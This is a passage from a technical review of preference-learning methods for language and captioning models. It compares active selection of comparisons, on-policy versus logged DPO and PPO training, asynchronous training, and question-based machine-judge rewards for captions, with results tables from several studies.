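Choosing comparisons by how informative they seemed showed no benefit in the clearest test on human judgements of text. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team had collected. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random, kept the one that a rule ranked as most informative, and revealed the human answer, until they had 4,096. They tried infomax, a form of Thompson sampling, and choosing the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50–50. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

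The ensemble's uncertainty predicted its errors poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike, because they all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in their final layer and the weights given to the training data. They add that a fixed pool of existing pairs may contain few that are especially informative.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had more success with new pairs and simulated raters. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and an ensemble of ten small networks guided the choice of two to compare. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what ordinary sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses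 already known to be poor. The researchers never trained the language model, and measured performance by having the reward model pick the best of 100 responses.

### Ten times fewer comparisons

For the 2026 study, Asghari's team at Google DeepMind trained the language model as well. They began with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Each prompt produced one comparison. They tested four ways of collecting and using the comparisons:

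| Variant | Source of the outputs | When training happens | Pair sent for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the comparisons are in | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | From scratch after every 400 batches, on all comparisons so far | Random |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch of 64 comparisons | Random pair from 16 outputs |
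| Information-directed | The current policy | After every batch of 64 comparisons | The pair from 16 outputs with the highest variance across the ensemble |

All four fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to train the policy. The information-directed variant adds an ensemble of 100 small networks that share the reward model's main body. Each member is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training makes the members' predictions similar for outputs like those already judged, while the fixed networks keep their predictions different for other outputs. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

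The selected pairs look sensible. For a prompt about a comment's sentiment, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy also learns from unjudged pairs. For each prompt in a batch, it trains on the judged pair and on the two outputs with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then trains on another 64 prompts with no new judgements. Although the simulated raters see the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions differ most, much of the policy's training comes from pairs with a large gap in predicted reward.

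Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get much worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version avoided the decline but lost some performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented the decline by adding a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. The signal for an output is normally its predicted probability of beating the other output, minus one half. If X has a predicted 60% chance of beating Y, the signals are +0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y. A nudge of 0.02, for example, changes them to +0.12 and −0.08.

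If the outputs were plain samples from the policy, the offset's effect would average out to zero, as a baseline's does. But the program sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each step, then selected the outputs with extreme predicted rewards. The offset therefore resembles a small amount of likelihood training on the model's own more probable outputs, which may keep the text from degrading.

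The information-directed variant performed as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as the offline variant did with 200,000. This tenfold gain includes the benefits of both online training and choosing pairs. The information-directed variant also outperformed the online variant, a comparison that isolates the effect of choosing pairs.

A simulator made all the choices between outputs and also scored the finished models, so no person judged any of the outputs. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It reproduces some of the randomness in people's choices, but not the effects of changing standards, misread instructions or fatigue.

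The paper also extrapolates to a 1,000-fold gain, where the information-directed variant would need only a million comparisons to match the offline variant's win rate at a billion. The team fitted curves to both variants' win rates and extended the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 comparisons available for training.

### No consistent gain in online DPO

Oh's team tested selection in online DPO, which uses newly judged pairs throughout training. Their active method selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, β log(p / p₀). They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several machine judges, ranging from an old, weak reward model (DeBERTa) to OpenAI's GPT-5.

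The table shows some results for training on harmlessness. Win rates are against the starting model, and the last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy on seven standard tests. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
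| GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection gave higher win rates for all three smaller models. Active selection helped mainly by preventing collapses with Gemma-2B, and with Llama under the weakest judge. In those cases, the accuracy change had a standard deviation of about 14 to 16 points across the random runs, so one bad run out of the three could account for most of the difference.

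Win rates did not reliably signal collapse. In one case, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty responses to all 16 prompts the team checked, even though its win rate under the Beaver reward model was above 70%. The captioner that Sharma's team trained on-policy had failed in the same way.

Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random selection (181 seconds compared with 9). That is hard to justify when a machine judge supplies cheap labels, but it matters less with human raters. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle. Even if a cycle produced only one comparison, that would be no more than the price of a cheap human judgement. The stronger objection to active selection is that it gave no consistent gain.

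### Comparing a likely winner with a likely loser

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of rules for choosing outputs. Thirty language models from 12 families answered each prompt, and an ensemble of reward models guided the choice of two answers. A large language model then scored both, and the higher-scoring answer became the preferred one.

The team introduced two rules that look for large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the best answer according to one random draw from the ensemble's range of rewards and the worst according to another. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest plausible gap, using the top of one answer's confidence interval and the bottom of the other's. Each rule produced a dataset of about 60,000 pairs for training the same eight-billion-parameter model:

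| Rule | Average gain on four tests after DPO | Gain of a reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging every answer | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model over small Qwen model, no judging | 13.7 | 10.0 |

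Double Thompson sampling found good answers but compared them with each other, which gave DPO little to learn from. The rules that pair a good answer with a weak one did far better. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim of comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the original, unselected dataset.

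About half of the gain from double reversed Thompson sampling came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges chat responses. Its average gain on the other three tests was 8.3 points, still above the 3.6 points for random selection.

The method in the last row of the table needs no raters, because it assumes that a large model's answer is always better than a small model's. This works surprisingly well for DPO but produces a poor reward model. With two other preference-training methods, IPO and SimPO, its advantage disappeared. A developer could make caption pairs the same way from a strong and a weak captioner, but a model trained on those pairs would learn to resemble the strong captioner, regardless of what people prefer.

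### Preference variance

DPO learns little from a prompt whose outputs all have similar rewards. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) use this to choose prompts. They sample five outputs for each prompt, use a reward model to estimate the probability that one output beats the other in every pair, and calculate the variance of those probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 0.25.

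If the captioner's three captions of the fruit stall have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the predicted probabilities for the better caption in each pair are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.69, and the preference variance is 0.0185. Three paraphrases with rewards of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88 would have a variance of about 0.00002.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Low variance therefore guarantees a small update, but a prompt with high variance may also produce a small update. The cube root also makes the limit loose. The paraphrases have about a thousandth of the fruit stall's variance, but their limit is about a tenth as high.

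The variance used in infomax measures how much several reward models' predictions differ for one pair, whereas preference variance measures how much one reward model's predictions differ across many pairs. A prompt can therefore have high preference variance even when the reward model already predicts exactly which outputs people prefer.

In experiments with two models and two sets of prompts, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.2 to 3.4 points compared with training on a random half. The same reward model chose the prompts and decided which outputs were preferred, so these gains don't show that human raters' preferences would be equally useful.

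Training on the top 10% of prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset gave a length-adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo's team calls the labels human annotations, but a language model produced them. The team also did not train on a random 10% for comparison. The full-data model had stopped improving after about 64% of the data, so a smaller random sample might have done nearly as well.

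### Why the results conflict

The main studies differ in almost every part of the method:

| Study | Rule | Model that guides selection | Baseline | Source of judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Infomax, Thompson sampling | Ensemble of similar fine-tuned models | Random pairs from the same pool | People | No gain |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling | Ensemble of 10 small networks | Two ordinary samples | Simulator | About a tenth of the comparisons |
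| Asghari and colleagues | Infomax over 16 outputs | Ensemble of 100 small networks | Offline training on random pairs | Simulator | Under a tenth of the comparisons |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompt entropy, then largest gap | The policy itself | Random pairs, also online | Machine judges | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Likely winner against likely loser | Ensemble of small networks | Random pairs from the same 30 answers | Language model | As little as one-sixth of the labels |
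| Guo and colleagues | Preference variance | One fixed reward model | Random prompts | Reward model | 0.2 to 3.4 points |

The results conflict partly because the baselines differ. Google DeepMind's tenfold gain is over offline training, while the random baseline in the study by Oh's team already had the advantages of online training.

A separate reward model, fitted to all the judgements so far, would probably be better for choosing outputs than the implicit reward gaps used by Oh's team. When DPO begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the gaps contain no information. Later, the gaps show where the policy has moved, which may have little to do with what the judge would prefer.

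The most important difference may be how the judgements enter training. In Asghari's method they improve a reward model, which then scores many other outputs, so one well-chosen judgement can affect the policy's training on thousands of outputs. In DPO, each judged pair is itself the training example. Asghari's team also tried online training without a reward model and found it uncompetitive. Consistent with this, Melikidze's team found that pairs selected by infomax were about as good as random ones for fitting a reward model but clearly worse for DPO.

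The studies also differ in the number and variety of candidates. Oh's team measured the gap between two responses per prompt, whereas Asghari's team chose from 16 outputs, Melikidze's from 30 and Dwaracherla's from 100. Thirty models of very different sizes produce larger differences in quality than repeated samples from one policy, so selecting for large gaps may help less with a single captioner.

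No study has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time. There is also little evidence from human raters. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which selects 50 pairs per round, also uses a reward model to label new outputs because human labels would cost too much. In the table, only Gleave and Irving used human judgements, and they found no gain. Their ensemble was weaker than newer ones, so a benefit is still possible, but nobody has yet shown a tenfold saving with human raters.

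### Captioning

Active learning appears to be untested for choosing which generated captions people should rate. In existing work on captioning, researchers use it to choose which images or videos need new human descriptions. *Active Learning for Video Description With Cluster-Regularized Ensemble Ranking* (Chan, Vijayanarasimhan and colleagues, 2020) combined ensemble disagreement with clustering to avoid selecting many similar videos. The method needed up to 60% less training data than strong alternatives. In *Learning to Caption Images through a Lifetime by Asking Questions* (2018), a captioner generated questions about concepts it was unsure of, such as an object in the picture, so the teacher didn't have to write a full caption. The researchers left tests with real people to future work.

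The methods for language models should transfer to captioning, since a captioner can generate 16 captions for an image as easily as a chatbot can generate 16 answers. But ensemble members usually share one image encoder, the network that turns a picture into numbers. If that encoder represents a cat as a dog, every member may score the caption that mentions a dog much higher than the correct one. The variance between their predictions will then be close to zero, so infomax will never send the mistake to a rater, though random selection sometimes will.

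Developers can also choose who judges a caption. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose the comparison and the rater together, based on each rater's expertise. This could help with medical images or images of bird species, where most raters can't tell whether a caption is true.

### When to select at random

Random selection is a sensible default for a first round of ratings, when no reward model exists to guide the choice, and for DPO on pairs from a single captioner. It also makes sense whenever a judgement costs less than the computation needed to choose which outputs to judge. It should still exclude duplicates and pairs that differ only in wording, because this takes almost no computation and removes many of the uninformative comparisons.

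Active selection is worth trying when human judgements are expensive, the captioner can generate many varied candidates, and the reward model is updated after each round of ratings before the next begins. Infomax is suitable when the ratings are meant to improve that reward model. For DPO, there is better evidence for pairing a likely winner with a likely loser.

A developer can cheaply test whether selection helps by spending half of one round's budget on random pairs and half on selected ones, training a reward model on each half, and comparing the two models' accuracy on a separate random set of human comparisons. The test set has to be random because accuracy on pairs chosen to be difficult is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary captions. Even if selection helps, it's worth keeping perhaps a fifth of later rounds random to catch errors that the whole ensemble shares.

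## Sample efficiency and stability of on-policy and off-policy training

Researchers use "sample efficiency" to mean needing fewer human judgements, fewer generated outputs, or less computation for training. Choosing outputs carefully can reduce the number of human judgements needed, but a method that reduces one of these three requirements can increase another.

Ziegler's team generated about 33 texts for every human judgement. Sharma's team trained an off-policy captioner that generated no captions during training. The on-policy captioner used the same ratings but needed far more computing time.

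Asghari's team reported a tenfold saving in comparisons. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) instead presents an off-policy method that needs fewer generated answers to match or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code, partly because it can train on old answers again. A program can mark these answers, so the method saves computing time but no human effort.

### Sources and updates

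Most of these costs depend on where the training outputs come from. The type of update is a separate choice:

| Source of outputs | Policy gradient | DPO and similar losses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE, self-critical training, GRPO with one update per batch | Online DPO with new pairs for every update |
| A slightly older version | PPO after its first update on a batch, asynchronous training, VESPO | Iterative DPO, with new pairs once per round |
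| A fixed log | The importance-weighted method used by Sharma's team, reweighting, doubly robust training | Ordinary DPO and IPO, or KTO for single outputs |

Training on older outputs reduces the need to generate new ones, but it reduces the need for human judgements only if people would otherwise have judged the new outputs. If a reward model fitted to the logged judgements scores the new outputs instead, a method in any row of the table can use the same set of human judgements.

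### What a log leaves out

If the model that generated the log gives the best caption for a photograph a probability of 0.001, a log of 1,000 samples for that photograph has a 37% chance of omitting the caption (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With four or five samples, about as many rated captions per image as Sharma's team had, the chance is more than 99%.

A network can still learn something about a caption that is missing from the log, because captions share features. If raters prefer captions that name the place for other photographs, the captioner may start naming it for this one too. However, the log needs enough variation in each feature that matters. For example, two captions that both leave out the place provide no evidence about whether people want it named.

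*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by comparing the variance of features in the best policy's outputs with their variance in the sampled outputs. If the best policy names the place in half of its captions, the variance of that feature is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the logging model names it once in 1,000 captions, the variance is about 0.001. The ratio of the first variance to the second, C, is about 250, and a higher ratio means worse coverage.

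On-policy training can improve its own coverage. If one round of training raises the share of captions that name the place to one in 100, C falls to about 25, and the next batch of comparisons is about ten times as informative about that feature. The researchers prove that this makes a large difference to the number of comparisons needed to bring the policy's parameters within a distance ε of the best ones. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the totals are:

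- from a fixed log, in the worst case: C / ε²
- from new outputs in each round: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε)

Here R limits how far the best parameters can be from the starting ones. With C = 250, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, training on the log takes 25,000 comparisons and on-policy training takes 900. These figures omit large constants, so only the contrast between them is meaningful. Both methods need roughly C comparisons before they learn much. After that, poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed to reach a given precision when training on the log, but not when training on-policy.

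The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the best policy is a softmax over fixed features, and that each batch is large enough. It also assumes that every new pair gets a label based on people's true preferences, a condition that a developer with a fixed set of ratings can't meet. If a reward model labels the new pairs, the policy converges on the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes.

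Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, the analysis suggests that a developer who has raters would do best to give them large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision. The batches in between can be smaller.

Kim's team also tested the idea on Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off and got worse after one pass. In a chat test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 45.4% after three on-policy rounds and to 41.3% after three passes over logged pairs.

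These comparisons matched the number of passes but not the number of labels. In the summarisation test, on-policy DPO used five times as many labelled pairs. The extra labelling is easy when a reward model does it, as it did here, but human raters would have had five times as much work.

### DPO against PPO

Several studies from 2024 examined whether generating new outputs helps enough to justify the effort when the human judgements stay the same. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compared ordinary DPO with PPO on dialogue, safety and programming.

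In the safety test, the source of the training answers mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model initially gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. Much of the gap arose because the log contained answers unlike those the model wrote. When the team first trained the model to imitate safe answers from the log, DPO reached 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers, labelled by a reward model, then raised this to 99.9%, though the answers were less helpful than those of the PPO model.

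The difference was smaller in dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

The differences were larger for code. On a set of contest problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after likelihood training, 22.4% after PPO, and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. But PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, so there was no reward model to exploit. A captioner trained on human ratings could exploit its reward model.

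PPO also needed careful tuning. With batches of 64, it reduced the share of introductory programming problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages recovered most of the loss, and larger batches raised the share to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it further, to 44.4%. This change barely affected the dialogue score, and with a learned reward it would weaken the restraint on the policy's drift from the original model.

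### The same loss with different outputs

Xu's team changed both the loss and the source of the outputs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss throughout, so only the source differed. In place of human raters, a preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the pairs in four public datasets and later judged the trained policies.

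One policy trained off-policy, directly on the labelled pairs. The other trained on-policy, using new pairs that it generated during training and that a smaller preference model labelled. The preference model had learned from the same labelled pairs. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the on-policy one generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried several settings for off-policy training and only one for on-policy training, so better tuning doesn't explain the gap.

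This result is surprising because the new labels contained no preference information that wasn't already in the log. The team tested several explanations.

To test coverage, a new policy was trained on every pair from an on-policy run, in random order. It saw the same outputs and labels as the on-policy model, but on three of the four datasets, all except the chat data, it did little better than a policy trained on the original log. Light shuffling did no harm, so the outputs don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

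Coverage alone therefore can't explain the advantage with this loss. But when the team used likelihood training on the preferred output of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as on-policy training. Order may matter most when training also lowers the probability of rejected outputs. In a shuffled log, the current policy almost never writes many of these outputs, and making them even less likely can harm its other outputs.

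Better outputs in the log didn't help much either. The team made a new log in which both outputs in each pair came from the finished on-policy model. The starting model barely improved when trained on these much better outputs. Pairs with at least one output from the starting model worked better. This seems to conflict with the finding by Melikidze's team that answers from a large and a small Qwen model made good DPO pairs for a third model. The two experiments used different losses and models, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

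### When fresh outputs matter

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the value of fresh outputs depends on how likely the starting model is to write good ones. They used artificial rewards so they could measure true performance. One reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, and the other favoured responses of about average length.

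Each update used 64 outputs, but the program generated up to 256 at a time, so some outputs were three updates old when they were used. These older outputs slowed PPO down when the goal was short responses, but made almost no difference when the goal was average-length responses.

Training on the same outputs repeatedly was less of a problem. PPO learned about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because clipping removes outputs whose probability has already changed a lot. A method that imitated the highest-scoring outputs did better with two passes than with one, but worse with many.

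Older outputs should be enough to teach a captioning model to leave out unsupported details, such as "half marathon" for a picture of runners, because the model already writes plainer captions. Teaching a model that writes single sentences to write detailed paragraphs is more likely to require newly generated outputs.

### A weak model may need the log first

On-policy training can also be the worse choice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice?*, trained three language models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either logged pairs or pairs that the model had just written. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

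| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Logged | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Logged, then logged | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Logged, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then logged | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which had already been trained extensively, improved most when trained on its own outputs in both rounds. Zephyr did best when trained on logged data in the first round and its own outputs in the second. Phi-2 improved little under any setup, and training on its own outputs in the first round made it worse.

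Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages. A model that rarely writes good answers needs varied examples from elsewhere, but once it writes good answers regularly, it gains more from high-quality pairs. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better but less varied than the log. In the first round, these pairs added 5.4 points and the log added 12.7. After a round on the log, the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points, while further training on the log added 3.0. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between enabling a model to produce useful behaviour and improving behaviour it can already produce.

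The team also offers a simple test of which source to use. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the model's own outputs with two from the log. If the model's own outputs win more often, train on those, and otherwise train on the log. At the start, Llama 3 won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. (The paper's formula for this score has the two sides reversed, but its algorithm and results fit this reading.)

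The test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases across five models, although several differences were under one point. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own outputs. It won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from training on the log.

### How old an output can be

In ordinary on-policy training, the machines that update the model wait until every output in the batch is finished, and one long output can hold up the rest. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating and updating at the same time. The generating machines receive new weights only at intervals, so some outputs come from a version of the model that is several updates old. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that longer intervals would make it easier to spread a training run over several data centres.

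The main risk is that a few outputs dominate the update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this with the effective sample size:

(sum of the importance weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Four outputs with weights of 1 have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, it is about 1.2, so the update depends almost entirely on one output. In tests on mathematics, reasoning and tool use, a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted the rise in variance that makes training unstable. The proposed remedy lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline chosen to minimise the variance. With it, training remained stable on outputs generated up to 128 updates earlier.

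Whether an output is too old depends on how much its probability has changed, rather than on a fixed number of updates. Three updates were enough to slow learning in one of the tests by Tajwar's team, while 128 did no serious harm with the right corrections. The change in probability depends on the learning rate and the length of the text. Long captions go out of date sooner because small changes in each token's probability multiply.

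Unfortunately, asynchronous training saves the most time on long captions. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) offers a compromise that stays strictly on-policy. Training starts on finished outputs while others are still in progress, and the order in which they finish doesn't affect the result. For one-sentence captions, the wait is short, so ordinary on-policy training is usually fine. For longer ones, a developer could allow a delay of one or two updates and shorten it if the effective sample size falls below about half of the batch, though that threshold is a rule of thumb rather than an experimental result.

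### Why captioning and translation disagreed

In nearly all these comparisons, models or test programs scored the results. In the two main experiments that trained on human ratings, Sharma's team found that training directly on logged ratings worked better than using a reward model, while Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler found the opposite in their translation study.

One cause, for which there is some direct evidence, is that on-policy training can stray too far from the rated captions. Sharma's reward model gave high scores to empty captions, which shows that it was unreliable on unfamiliar text. But this doesn't explain why the on-policy captioner in the final comparison, which hadn't collapsed, was no better than its starting point. Its smaller batches may be part of the reason, since batch size mattered a great deal for PPO in tests by Xu's team.

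The other explanations for the difference between the two methods are inferences. The translation reward model also learned from 90,000 extra translations with scores computed from BLEU, which was also the final test metric. Those scores contained information from reference translations. Direct training on the students' 800 ratings had neither the extra translations nor the reference information, so the extra data could account for the whole difference.

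The number of ratings probably mattered too. Sharma's team had about 130,000 rated captions, roughly 160 times the students' 800 ratings. A log that size contains many examples of each common mistake. With so few ratings, direct training soon runs out of examples, whereas a reward model can score any number of new translations.

The on-policy captioner had no KL penalty to limit drift, and adding one might have prevented its failure. Hegde et al. got some improvement from a reward model for audio captions, so the captioning task itself doesn't explain the failure.

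Most likely, the captioning study compared a large log with a poorly restrained reward model, while the translation study compared a tiny log with a reward model that had plenty of extra data. Neither result is a good guide to what would happen with a large log and a reward model that works well on new outputs.

### How each approach fails

Training on a log can look successful while the outputs get worse. In experiments by Tang's team, policies trained on the log learned to pick the preferred output in 60–70% of logged pairs. Policies trained on their own outputs did so in less than half, yet wrote better responses. Accuracy on the log is therefore a poor way to decide when to stop training. It is better to read new captions after each pass and have people compare a sample of them with the starting model's captions.

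During training against a reward model, the reward rises while the model's accuracy falls. Tang's team measured this drop in accuracy as the policy moved away from the original pairs. They also found that their preference model tended to favour whichever response came first, and that training readily exploited this. They fixed it by scoring every pair in both orders. To catch problems like these, a developer can regularly have people judge a few recent pairs and check how often the reward model's preferences match theirs.

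On-policy training can also stall because none of the model's own outputs are good enough to learn from, as may have happened with Phi-2. The sign is that the best of, say, 16 captions for an image is hardly better than the average one. Sampling more captions from the same model won't help much, but adding corrected captions or captions from a better model might.

### Choosing an approach

Before choosing, a developer should run two tests:

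1. **Test the reward model on unfamiliar captions.** If the log contains captions from several captioners, fit the reward model without one of them and check its accuracy on that captioner's outputs. Then give it empty captions, single full stops and captions of other images, all of which should score badly. If raters are available, 300 comparisons of the current captioner's outputs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about five percentage points. At 142 seconds each, the time that annotators for Cheng's team needed, that is about 12 hours of work.
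2. **Compare the log with the captioner.** For a few hundred images, find out whether people prefer the logged captions or the current captioner's. A reward model that passed the first test can stand in for people here.

The results, together with the size of the log and access to raters, suggest where to start:

| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Logged captions are clearly better than the captioner's own | Train on the log first, then repeat the second test |
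| Raters are available during training | Work in rounds: judge new captions, update the reward model, then train on-policy |
| No raters, but the reward model passes | On-policy training with a KL penalty |
| No raters, the reward model fails, and the log has tens of thousands of ratings | Train on the ratings directly, with importance weights or a KL penalty |
| No raters, the reward model fails, and the log has only a few thousand ratings | Add other data to the reward model and test it again, or keep the current captioner |

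More than one row can apply. Zephyr, for instance, did best when it trained first on the log and then on its own outputs. The sizes in the table are rough, because no study has varied the number of human ratings while comparing all these methods. If a log's size falls between two of them, direct training takes less compute to try, since it needs no reward model and generates no captions.

A developer who has raters but little computing power can replace the reward model with iterative DPO, using a few thousand new comparisons per round. Iterative DPO uses up human judgements faster, because each one trains the captioner on only one pair.

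## Machine judges in place of human raters for captions

In much of the captioning work of 2025 and 2026, machine judges score the captions for on-policy training, partly because people take a long time to check captions of several paragraphs. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained on about 29,000 images with eight captions each, or 232,000 captions in a single pass. Cheng's annotators took 142 seconds per comparison. Even at half that time per caption, people would need about 4,600 hours to score them all, and every update would have to wait for their scores.

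The main designs build the reward from general-purpose models, reference captions and questions about the image, rather than fitting a reward model to human ratings. What the captioner learns therefore depends on what those parts can check.

### Questions answered from the caption alone

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, count a caption as good if it lets a reader who can't see the image answer questions about it. The reader is a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It receives the caption and a multiple-choice question, and its accuracy is the reward:

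R(c) = (1/N) × Σ [the answer to question k, given caption c, is correct]

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and N is the number of questions the program draws. The program shuffles the answer options each time because the language model tends to favour certain options.

Suppose the program uses eight questions about the fruit stall and the language model answers six correctly. The reward is 6/8 = 0.75. If the captioner adds "a dog is asleep under the table" when there is no dog, the reward is still 0.75, because none of the questions concerns a dog. If the caption also gives the price on a sign, and that lets the language model answer a seventh question correctly, the reward rises to 0.875 despite the false statement about the dog. GRPO would then favour this caption over a shorter, entirely true caption of the same image.

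Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions, and the team kept only those that a three-billion-parameter version answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. "What colour are the bananas?" would probably fail this filter, since a model can guess yellow without seeing the image. Because the filter also discards questions that the smaller model gets wrong with the image, and the captioner starts as a copy of that model, the reward mostly concerns details that the captioner could already make out but often left unmentioned. About 75,000 images remained, including charts and documents.

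To test the captioner, Xing's team had a language model answer questions from eleven benchmarks using only the captions. Average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, matching the accuracy with captions from the 72-billion-parameter model. The gain was largest for images full of text and numbers. Accuracy on infographics rose from 40.2% to 64.8%, but on one set of mathematical figures it rose only from 22.6% to 23.4%.

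This test has the same form as the reward, and a fine-tuned copy of the same language model gave the answers, so part of the gain could come from adapting to that particular model. But other researchers found a similar improvement on CaptionQA, a separate benchmark of questions answered from captions. In *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), the finished captioner scored 82.6 on it, compared with 70.0 for the starting model.

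Training needed few questions per image. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 48.0%, and three questions per image raised it to 48.5%. A likely reason is that the captioner never sees the questions, so it has to describe anything that might come up. That also encourages it to guess at details it can't see clearly.

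### Separate rewards for completeness and correctness

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *CCCaption*. When they rewarded a captioner for answered questions but did nothing to discourage false statements, the reward kept rising late in training while the captions became markedly less accurate. They also found that the published CapRL captioner was slightly less truthful than its starting model, scoring 66.9 against 67.8 on a set of tests for false statements.

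Their remedy is a second reward. A program splits each caption into at most five statements, and a vision-language model scores every statement from 0 to 1 against the image. The average is the correctness reward, and the total is

R = 0.05 × completeness + 0.95 × correctness

where completeness is again the share of questions answered from the caption. If a caption answers six of eight questions and its five statements are all true, it earns 0.9875. If one statement is false and scores 0, it earns 0.7975. One false statement costs 0.19, about thirty times what another correct answer adds. Completeness still has an effect, because false statements are fairly rare. When all the captions of an image are equally accurate, the questions alone decide which ones training favours.

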